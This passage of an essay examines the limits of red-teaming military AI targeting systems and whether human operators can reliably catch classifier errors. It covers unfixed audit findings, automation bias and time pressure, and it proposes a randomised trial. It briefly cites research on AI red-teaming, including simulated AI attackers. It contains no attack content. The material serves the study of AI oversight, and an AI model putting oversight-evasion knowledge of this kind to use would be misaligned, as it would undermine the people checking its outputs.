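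Organisations do not always fix the weaknesses that red teams find. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that, since 2015, TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses from covert tests to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, the process had formally resolved none of them, and TSA had sometimes taken up to seven months just to assign an office to start work. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that some weaknesses identified by the red teams that attack the Pentagon's computer networks remained unfixed even after an earlier audit. MeriTalk reports that the reasons included failing to assess how the weaknesses affected missions and failing to prioritise resources for fixing them.

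Gerber replies that the organisation is at fault, not red-teaming. The proposed solution is to show commanders the findings and require planners to record why they reject any. After the audit, Pentagon leaders agreed to require reports on fixes, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon’s Watchdog Says* (2020).

Such rules help only if someone enforces them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a 2025 audit of airport checkpoints whose key finding the Department of Homeland Security classified as Top Secret. The department allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the final report, TSA hadn't sent the response that federal law and department policy require within 90 days. Gerber is right that the red team didn't cause this, but a commander deciding whether to pay for an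 exercise has to consider whether the organisation receiving the results will act on them.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Covert tests can avoid this problem, but they are hard to keep secret. GAO found factors that could compromise the quality of tests run by airport staff, and TSA later concluded that results from its own covert tests weren't reliable enough for national analysis. TSA developed a new testing process in 2020.

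Planting errors in live operations could put a false target on a real list. A safer check is to compare the exercise with ordinary work. If operators spend 25 seconds on each label in the exercise but 4 seconds on a normal shift, the exercise has measured their ability rather than their usual performance.

Critics also point out that software changes quickly, so last year's findings may no longer apply. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests periodic red-teaming to see whether updates create new weaknesses or undo old fixes. Repeating a full exercise after every update would be impractical for software that changes every few weeks.

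Findings about operators should, however, last longer than findings about software. An update may stop the classifier from mistaking trucks for launchers, but operators who stop checking labels after a long run of correct ones will probably keep doing that. They may check less, because a more accurate classifier produces longer runs. A unit could rerun the software tests after each update and repeat the test with operators when accuracy, workload or the display changes substantially.

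Finally, red teams can share the blind spots of the people who hire them. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that repeating an exercise may not cover more risks if the organisation assembles the team the same way. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran simulations in which changing only the instructions given to an AI attacker affected how often its attacks succeeded. A supplier that asks a red team to "test the classifier" is therefore unlikely to learn much about the commander who sets the hourly rate.

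Red-teamers' working conditions can make such blind spots harder to notice, because a tired team that can't discuss its methods with outsiders has fewer chances to discover what it missed. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) says that non-disclosure agreements often hide how the work is done and that few studies have examined red-teaming itself. It also raises concerns about how organisations choose red-teamers and about the psychological effects of repeated exposure to harmful content. Majumdar and colleagues add that such strain can reduce productivity.

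Outside members and published instructions would help, but no red team can check everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

### Can a tested operator be a reliable safeguard?

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will decide. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It also reports that the Maven Smart System allowed 20 people to do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, each person is now responsible for a hundred times as much of it. Cooper's assurance does not show whether that person would notice a mistake.

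The case for optimism is that people can learn to oversee machines and designers can make oversight easier. Kahn and colleagues attribute automation bias mainly to human factors and training, which implies that armed forces can reduce it. Larwood and colleagues argue that studying failures in human-machine interactions early lets designers intervene before a system enters service. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a researcher who ran an experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross objects that people often claim, without evidence, that automation bias affects targeting.

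Sceptics think these efforts fail under the conditions of war. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) claims that human oversight of autonomous weapons "collapses under realistic operational conditions", because machines act too fast and people start approving their decisions automatically. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) cites earlier work by Cummings and Johnson that raises the concern that time pressure can make oversight more formal than meaningful. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* goes further, citing experiments by Green and Chen to call the human in the loop "cognitively incapable" of reliably correcting an AI's errors.

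That last claim is too strong. People working with an AI identified birds better than either did alone, so people can sometimes tell when a machine is wrong. But the sceptics have a good point about time. None of the remedies above has been shown to work when an operator has only a few seconds, and those that make people think take time the operator doesn't have. Neither the cadets' performance nor the Israeli soldiers' reluctance, the optimists' best military evidence, shows that red-teaming a unit and fixing the problems found leads operators to catch more errors months later.

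A randomised trial could test the disagreement. Some units would go through a red-team exercise and make the recommended changes, while others would keep their usual training and equipment. Three months later, a separate team would give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong labels, with 30, 10 or 3 seconds to judge each one. The team would measure how well operators distinguished right labels from wrong ones, so that a group couldn't score better just by rejecting more labels.

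A trial would need about 75 operators in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught, if each operator saw ten wrong labels at a given speed and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1. It would need more if operators in the same unit tended to behave alike. This would be a large exercise, but still small compared with fielding a targeting system across an army.

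The optimists would expect the improved units to keep an advantage as operators had less time to check each label, and the sceptics would expect it to disappear. If the advantage held at 30 seconds but vanished at 10, each side would be right about a different pace of work. A commander could then slow the flow of labels enough for operators to check them, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
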